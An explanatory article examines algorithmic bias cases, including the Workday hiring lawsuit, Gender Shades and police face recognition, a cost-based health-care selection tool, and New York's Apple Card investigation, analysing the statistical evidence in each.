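Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, according to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). He said every employer had turned him down, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His CV lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, which could reveal his race much as a women's college reveals gender. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing staff and so may reproduce old biases.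 Workday disputes this, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) from Columbus' BIN 1230.

A hundred rejections are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with those odds each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But odds vary greatly between people and jobs, and among so many applicants, some will be rejected that many times in a row without any discrimination.

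The judge, Rita Lin, has ruled mainly on which claims can go ahead:

- In July 2024 she allowed claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers that had handed screening over to it, but rejected the claim of intentional discrimination.
- In May 2025 she let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. As her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains, the standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and she did not weigh the competing evidence.
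- In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) noted Workday's argument that two federal appeals courts had held the opposite.
- In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, even for people living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed one plaintiff's disability claim, but dismissed another's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

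Workday told HR Dive that "the claims in the suit are false", and that its tools look only at job qualifications and make no hiring decisions. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills on an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In 2025 Lin answered a similar argument by noting that software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone.

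In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger class of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from both the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not.

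The first two points could seriously weaken the case, but the comparison of employers is less persuasive. People joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so they would report rejections from both groups of employers whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would include the outcomes of all applicants, including those who got jobs.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting that kind of evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday did not legally control it, or the data from Workday's own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, even though Workday publicly mentions that it tests for bias. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman,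 Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests to keep them privileged. That is sensible advice for a defendant, but it also lets a company advertise its testing while withholding the results from the people it rejects.

In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. She will hear arguments over the class and the age group on 9 March 2027.

### Federal retreat and state rules

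Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991, and Mobley can still rely on it. But the government has become less willing to enforce it. When Workday tried to have the case dismissed, the EEOC supported Mobley and cited its own guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software. It later deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

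If courts adopted the Justice Department's June 2026 view that liability should require signs of likely intent, Mobley's race claim would be hard to sustain, because Lin has already found that he did not adequately allege intent. Meanwhile, private plaintiffs must gather evidence with less help from federal agencies.

Some states and cities have their own rules. The California ruling in June relied on a state supreme court decision that makes a company acting for an employer directly liable for its own part in discrimination. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Colorado passed a law requiring employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. In March 2026, HR Dive expected it to take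 effect at the end of June.

Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Workday argues that its customers are responsible for rejections, and in Connecticut those customers can't defend themselves by blaming the software.

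## 2018: Gender Shades and facial analysis

Outsiders never got to test Amazon's hiring tool, but they could test face-analysis software more easily because several companies sold it as an online service that would process anyone's photographs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how accurately three of these services classified people's gender. The services were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but wrong about 21 to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. Microsoft sold one of the three services.

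### Finding, describing and matching faces

People often use "face recognition" for three different tasks:

- Face detection finds a face in a picture. HP's webcam failed at this in 2009.
- Face analysis guesses something about the person, such as gender or age. Gender Shades tested this.
- Face recognition judges whether two photographs show the same person. A phone makes a one-to-one comparison when it checks its owner's face. Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares one photograph with a whole database.

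Recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and gives each pair of faces a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the developer or user chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

A program can do well at one task and badly at another, so how well it guesses gender is only indirect evidence of how well it works in police searches. Amazon later relied heavily on this point.

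### 1,270 members of parliament

Researchers already had standard collections of faces for testing, but most of the people in them had light skin. Buolamwini and Gebru checked two and found that lighter-skinned people made up 80 per cent of one, the US government's IJB-A, and 86 per cent of the other. The makers of many collections had also used face-detection software to gather the pictures, so faces the software tended to miss were less likely to be included.

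They therefore built a collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had relatively high shares of women, and the countries' populations were mostly at opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, using only "male" and "female" because the companies' products offered no other options.

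In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii.

| Share of faces given the wrong gender | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
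| **Everyone** | **6.3%** | **10.0%** | **12.1%** |

According to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*, two of the services had error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 per cent for women with the darkest skin (type VI), close to the 50 per cent that tossing a coin would give.

### How the average hid the errors

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised that its service was right about 94 per cent of these faces. At the rates in the table, and with approximate group sizes, it misclassified about 56 of 271 darker-skinned women, 19 of 318 darker-skinned men, 5 of 296 lighter-skinned women and 0 of 385 lighter-skinned men. That is 80 mistakes among 1,270 people, or 6.3 per cent, but 70 per cent of the mistakes were on darker-skinned women, who made up 21 per cent of the collection.

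Looking at gender or skin type alone would not have revealed the full problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women.

The disparity would have been even harder to see with older test collections. In IJB-A, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men. If each service had kept the same error rate for each group on a collection with that mix, the overall error rate would have been about 2 per cent for Microsoft, 3 per cent for Face++ and 5 per cent for IBM, and a company that tested only on such a collection could have believed its product was nearly finished.

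Differences between the parliaments' photographs can't explain the whole gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's service still misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes. This group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the perfect score for them could have been partly luck.

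The test doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. The researchers noted that the services may have been trained on too few examples of certain face shapes, or of the ways that women in some countries wear their hair and make-up.

### What the companies replied

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, without naming any of them in it. The names became public in February 2018, when The New York Times covered the results. Security researchers report software flaws in a similar way, giving the maker time to respond before the public finds out.

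IBM responded most fully. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI, said the company had a new model, trained on a more balanced set of half a million images, that was "much more balanced in terms of accuracy". IBM repeated the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve its technology, and released an update in June 2018. Megvii updated Face++ the same month, but the researchers found no detailed reply from Megvii in the English-language sources they searched.

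For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three services on the same portraits in August 2018. They also used the portraits to test two services that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon's Rekognition, which the company was promoting to police, and the product of a small firm called Kairos.

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
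| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so they had not made the services worse for everyone else to close the gap. Amazon's and Kairos's services made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

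IBM's 3.46 per cent and the retest's 17 per cent differ mainly because IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. In a hypothetical group of 100 women, the software gets 17 wrong, but it is highly confident about only 58 of the 100 and gets two of those wrong. The error rate among those 58 is 3.4 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the lower one leaves out the 42 women about whom the software was less confident. A company that reports the lower figure should also say how many people it left out, and from which groups.

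### Did naming the companies cause the change?

Raji and Buolamwini argued that publicly naming the companies had pushed them to act. The timing fits their argument, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The companies also competed with one another, so none would have wanted to be the only one left with a bad result.

But Puri said in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If so, IBM began around May or June 2017, half a year before the researchers sent it their results. He also said that IBM had decided to address Buolamwini's questions directly, including by testing the model on her collection. The study may have influenced how IBM tested and presented the model more than it influenced the decision to build it.

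The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested their services on these portraits in 2017. Amazon's error rate might already have been 31 per cent then, or it might have fallen from, say, 50 per cent without any public pressure. The large improvement for darker-skinned women isn't conclusive either, because the group with the most errors had the most room to improve. A better experiment would have tested all five services at the start and chosen at random which companies to name.

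Naming the companies probably sped up the work at Microsoft and perhaps at Megvii, but the evidence isn't enough to determine by how much. The retest is much stronger evidence that the problem was fixable, because two of the companies nearly eliminated it within about six months of receiving the paper. That makes it hard to argue that dark skin is too difficult to photograph or classify.

### Amazon's objections

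Amazon disputed the retest in January 2019. Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud-computing business, objected that guessing gender is different from identifying a person, and that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition. He also said that police should use a confidence threshold of 99 per cent, and that Amazon's own facial recognition test had found no false matches at that setting.

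The two tasks are different, but that doesn't rebut the results. Raji and Buolamwini tested the gender classification that Amazon sold and found that it misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women. In April 2019, AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio defended the study in an open letter. They argued that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to worry about the other, and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

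The ACLU had already tested the recognition feature in July 2018 by searching for all 535 members of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. Eleven of them were people of colour, who made up about 20 per cent of Congress. Roughly 10 per cent of members of colour were falsely matched, compared with 4 per cent of other members. If false matches had been equally likely for everyone, the chance of so many falling on members of colour would have been about 1.5 per cent. This is fair evidence of a gap, though it comes from a small number of errors.

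Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a threshold of 80 per cent, and that this was too low for police work. But 80 per cent was Rekognition's default setting, and police departments didn't have to change it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer that Amazon had featured in its marketing, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't use a threshold at all. Police were therefore not necessarily using the product with the 99 per cent threshold that Amazon recommended.

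### False matches in government tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published a much broader study of facial recognition in December 2019. Its researchers tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people from government databases. Amazon had not submitted its software for testing.

In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. But several algorithms from Asian developers had no large gap between Asian and white faces. The study did not investigate causes, but Patrick Grother, its lead author, suggested that differences in training data could explain this. In one-to-many searches of an FBI database, false matches were most common for African American women, though some algorithms had no large gap, and the fairest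 were also among the most accurate.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the actual error rates were tiny. In one example, the false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1 per cent. The association also argues that companies are less likely to deploy the weaker algorithms that NIST tested.

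This is a reasonable point about unlocking a phone, but small rates add up when police search a large database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons, and two men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then produces an average of 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 false matches, and a search for a man who isn't in it produces 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.008. After 1,000 searches of each kind, police would have about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, even though four-fifths of the photographs show men. Some newer algorithms don't compare faces one pair at a time and can keep false matches from increasing with the size of the database.

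The software has since become far more accurate. In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother said current algorithms could find his 2004 portrait among 12 million others from a picture of him in full profile. But NIST's 2025 results still showed more false matches for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the very young and old. The gap varied widely between algorithms. After adjusting for the number of people from each group in the database, NIST estimated that one algorithm falsely matched West African women about 60 times as often as eastern European women, and another about four times as often.

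Poor lighting mostly causes missed matches. False match rates differ between groups even in high-quality portraits, so better photographs would not solve this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists a group's underrepresentation in the training data as one possible cause of the difference. NIST also advises users to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches, which any police force could do without waiting for better software.

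### Where the new faces came from

If some of the errors occurred because the training data left out certain groups of people, companies needed more photographs of those groups. Some companies got them in ways that drew new complaints.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs with measurements of each face, to help researchers make facial recognition software fairer. The pictures came from Flickr, where the photographers had chosen licences that let others reuse their work. The people pictured had not agreed to the use of their faces in facial recognition research. NBC News reported in March 2019 that photographers and their subjects did not know IBM was using the pictures. IBM said people could ask to have pictures removed, but they first had to know they were in the collection.

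Google had a similar aim for the face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors were offering people $5 gift cards to have their faces scanned. Former workers said they had been told to seek out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and to hide that they were recording faces. Google suspended the collection and said it had wanted the phone to work for everyone. That aim was sensible, but Google could have met it just as well with informed volunteers and fair pay.

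The same concern affected Gender Shades. Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, no longer distributes the parliamentarians' portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It released the services' original outputs instead. Withholding the portraits protects the people pictured but makes it harder for others to repeat the test.

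### Better software or none

Critics of biased face software disagreed about whether to improve it or stop using it. Those who wanted to improve it could point to its benefits. Police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists. If police are going to use the technology anyway, fewer false matches should also mean fewer innocent people becoming suspects.

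Phillip Atiba Goff, then president of the Center for Policing Equity, argued that more accurate software would put people at greater risk of losing their privacy and freedom, The Urban News reported after Gender Shades came out. For example, a Black protester may have more to fear from software that identifies her correctly than from software that can't.

Equal error rates would not guarantee equal harm either. If police search a database for 3,000 Black people and 1,000 white people who aren't in it, a false-match rate of 1 per cent for each group would produce false matches for 30 Black people and 10 white people. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters mainly in stores in non-white areas, and the false-positive rates were also higher in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators banned it from using the technology in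 its stores for five years.

Buolamwini's position drew on both sides. She thought flawed technology shouldn't be used, and any technology people adopted needed standards. This seems the most useful approach if the question of whether a product works is kept separate from whether it should be used. A test like Gender Shades can show whether a product works equally well for different groups, but a town can reasonably decide that its police shouldn't have even an accurate one. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had all banned city use of face recognition by the end of 2019.

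### The 2020 withdrawals

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and in 2021 extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until Congress regulated it.

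IBM ended a product, whereas Amazon and Microsoft ruled out one kind of customer. In 2023, however, IBM signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that would match faces as well as fingerprints. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance.

In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed a person's gender, age and emotional state from their face. The gender feature's error rate for darker-skinned women had been below 2 per cent for years, so accuracy can't have been the only reason. A tool that can only label people male or female will mislabel some of them, however well it performs on a test.

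Police kept using face recognition after the withdrawals because smaller companies already supplied much of the market. Michigan's police, for example, bought their system from the contractor DataWorks Plus.

### Robert Williams and other wrongful arrests

That system led to the first publicly known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They had searched a state database for matches to a blurry image from the shop's security video, and the results included his old driving-licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

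Police had also shown his photograph, among others, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, and she picked him out. Her choice was not independent confirmation, because a face search finds people who resemble the suspect. A witness who then compares the same faces is likely to choose the same person, even if he is innocent.

Police often search without a similarity threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the suspect isn't in the database, all of those faces belong to other people. Investigators are supposed to rule them out, but Grother pointed out that people are much worse than current software at comparing strangers' faces. Human review is therefore a weak safeguard unless investigators also look for other evidence, such as where the person was at the time.

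In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. The city also agreed to train its officers and review earlier cases that used the technology. These rules address the cause of Williams's arrest more directly than better software would have, because even very good software can suggest the wrong person from a blurry picture.

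The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, and FAS reported that most involved Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search based on a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail for a fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been.

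Nine cases are few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police alone attributed to face recognition in about five years. But they are only the cases that came to light, and an innocent person who pleads guilty may never learn that police used face recognition. The racial pattern fits the higher false match rates in NIST's tests, though it could also arise because police searched for Black suspects more often.

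### British police searches

British police use software to compare pictures from security cameras, phones and social media with the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the software, which Cognitec makes. When the people searched for weren't in the database, the software at a low threshold returned false matches in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people.

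The figure for Black people was a misleading average, much like the ones in Gender Shades, because the rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 9.9 per cent for Black women. In 10,000 such searches for each group, police would get about 4 false matches for white people, 40 for Black men and 990 for Black women.

Police leaders had known of the bias since September 2024, according to DESIblitz. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a higher threshold would have reduced the bias, but forces complained that it produced fewer potential suspects and successfully lobbied to keep the old setting. A higher threshold does miss some guilty people. But to get the extra leads, the forces accepted a much higher risk of false suspicion for some groups than for others, and the public had no say in it.

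Britain's data regulator, the ICO, had not known either, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee local forces, described "a concerning in-built bias".

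The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the size of the test. If 1,000 searches for each group produced one false match for white people and four for Black people, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though the rate for Black people was four times as high. Publishing the counts for each subgroup would show how much the new algorithm improved on the old one. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that the Home Office planned to try out the new algorithm in early 2026 and had asked the police inspectorate to review how forces used facial recognition.

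On 4 November 2026, the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The inspectorate's report came out the following week and found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This finding need not contradict the Home Office if forces were still using the old software when inspectors visited.

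Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some acted on matches without enough further checks. Others searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. Inspectors also found custody photographs that police should already have deleted, so some people at risk of a false match should no longer have been in the database.

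## 2019–2021: a health programme, a credit card and photo cropping

In three cases between 2019 and 2021, investigators had data from inside the organisation, whereas most people who tested face software could only send it photographs and count the mistakes. Researchers used a hospital's records to study a tool that chose patients for extra care, and found a large racial bias. New York's financial regulator examined a bank's data on credit card applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. Twitter tested its own photo-cropping software and found a smaller bias than its users' pictures had suggested.

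### Choosing patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to identify the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, examined one widely used tool. The paper did not name it, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, made by UnitedHealth Group and sold by its Optum business.

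The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually, they also had the tool's inputs, scores and target. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, among patients with equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The tool did not use race as an input.

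The bias arose because the tool predicted what each patient's care would cost in the following year, rather than how ill the patient was. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

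In an invented example, Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, have the same four chronic conditions. Carol sees her specialists regularly, and her care will cost $10,000 next year. Denise can't easily get time off work and lives far from the clinic, so she gets less care, and hers will cost $8,200. The tool predicts both figures exactly, and the hospital selects anyone above $9,500, so Carol gets a nurse and Denise doesn't. If Denise had a fifth condition that added $1,500 to her costs, she would reach $9,700 and qualify, but she would then be sicker than Carol.

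All the patients in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested other causes, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cited a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Black patients in the hospital's records had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as we might expect if some of them were getting care late.

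Cost was a flawed measure of what people cared about, like the arrest records used to test COMPAS, but there were reasons to choose it as a target. Insurers already record it, one aim of the programmes is to save money, and a Society of Actuaries review had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted it. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and may increase spending on ordinary care. They may be especially helpful to a patient who costs little because she rarely sees a doctor.

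### What changed with the target

The researchers measured the bias by simulating a selection without it. They replaced white patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A real tool that predicted illness instead of cost would probably not produce as large a change as the simulation did, although news reports often treated the simulation's 46.5 per cent figure as the result of that switch. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no tool can predict perfectly. It also moved only Black patients above the threshold, although some white patients below it were presumably sicker than others above it.

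The researchers' other experiment better shows what changing a model's prediction target could do. They trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted, and compared the patients with the top 3 per cent of scores.

| Target | Black share of top patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
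| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of spending nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way had more of the illness the programme was meant to manage, although spending was predicted less accurately. Hospitals can count only diagnosed conditions, so this target may still miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

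The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then trained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, without changing the inputs or training procedure. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent.

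This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias. It is weaker evidence about patients, because the trial used stored records, which left out people on public insurance. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) called the reduction "far from a perfect solution" but used it to argue that algorithms should be open to inspection, because outsiders can't help correct faults they can't see.

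Doctors had the final say on enrolling many patients and could see extra information from their records as well as the software's score, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of the people who enrolled. Picking at random from people with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

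### Hospitals after the study

Optum replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. The company also told customers to make sure that underserved patients got effective care, as Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias*, a law review article. Both statements put the responsibility on hospitals for using a cost prediction to measure need. Hospitals share that responsibility, but Optum's own marketing encourages this use. A later product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, advertises the tool as a way to find "individuals who will benefit most from population health management programs".

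On 25 October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. The Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) that UnitedHealth defended the product. Neither side appears to have announced how the matter ended.

The researchers hoped to include the new target in a future version through unpaid work with the company. There seems to be no public evidence of how many hospitals ever received such a version, or whether more Black patients now get extra care as a result.

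The problem was also wider than one product. A year after the study, the health news site STAT found the same kind of bias in several algorithms that hospitals used across the country, as Ross (2020) reported in *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care*. Obermeyer said in 2023 that many of the algorithms used to choose patients still had it, in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*

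By January 2025, federally funded health systems faced a May deadline to check their clinical tools for discrimination. STAT's *As deadline looms, health systems rush to ensure clinical algorithms don't discriminate* (2025) said it was unclear how they would do so. Hospitals had already replaced several tools that used race to predict patients' results. But a check that looked only for race among the inputs would have missed the bias in Impact Pro, which did not use race.

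### Two husbands and their credit limits

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card for iPhone users, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got one and how much they could borrow. On 7 November the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, replied that his own limit was 10 times his wife's and that they had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

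Hansson blamed a "black box" algorithm, and customer service staff couldn't explain the difference to him. Goldman Sachs replied that the algorithm did not use gender as an input. American law bars lenders from considering an applicant's sex, but leaving it out does not rule out a disparate impact, because other facts in a credit file might act as proxies.

Within days the bank reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands', which didn't help applicants without famous spouses. The increases looked like an admission that the original limits were wrong, but the bank might also have made them to end bad publicity.

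### What New York found

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated for more than a year. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), it read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method that can compare men and women while holding other characteristics constant, and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. It found no unlawful discrimination, either by disparate treatment or disparate impact.

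The bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the department. The reasons included credit scores, income, existing debts and missed payments, and all were lawful.

Lenders assess each applicant's own borrowing record, although many of the couples believed that shared finances entitled them to equal limits. If only the husband's name is on the mortgage, the monthly payments build only his credit history, even if his wife earns half the money. The Apple Card made such differences more visible than usual because it did not let a cardholder add a spouse as an authorised user. Each spouse had to apply alone, and they could then compare their limits.

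The department did criticise the bank's service and transparency. New customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their limit, a rule that Goldman Sachs dropped soon after the tweets. Federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so the bank did not break the law by giving Hansson's wife no reason for hers. Still, the department thought the bank had rushed to meet a launch date and was unprepared to deal with customers who were surprised by its decisions. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs started a programme that told rejected applicants how to qualify. More than 70,000 people had joined by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had received a card.

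### How true stories can mislead

The two husbands' stories could be accurate and still be weak evidence of how the bank treated women in general. Suppose 100,000 couples apply for a card, and in 1 per cent of them one spouse gets ten times the other's limit. If men and women are equally likely to get the higher limit, the man gets it in 500 couples and the woman in the other 500. If the couples in which the man got more suspect sexism and post their results, while the others blame a quirk of the credit system and don't post, the public sees hundreds of real examples of men getting higher limits, even though the lender's decisions have no gender gap.

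A few examples can't show whether a lender discriminates. That requires data on everyone who applied, which only the bank had. The tweets were therefore poor evidence of discrimination, though they justified an investigation.

MacRumors reported the result under the headline *Investigation Clears Goldman Sachs of Apple Card Gender Bias* (2021). "Clears" fairly describes the legal finding, but it suggests a broader conclusion than the inquiry could support, because comparing men and women with the same credit characteristics leaves out any disadvantage that those characteristics themselves carry.

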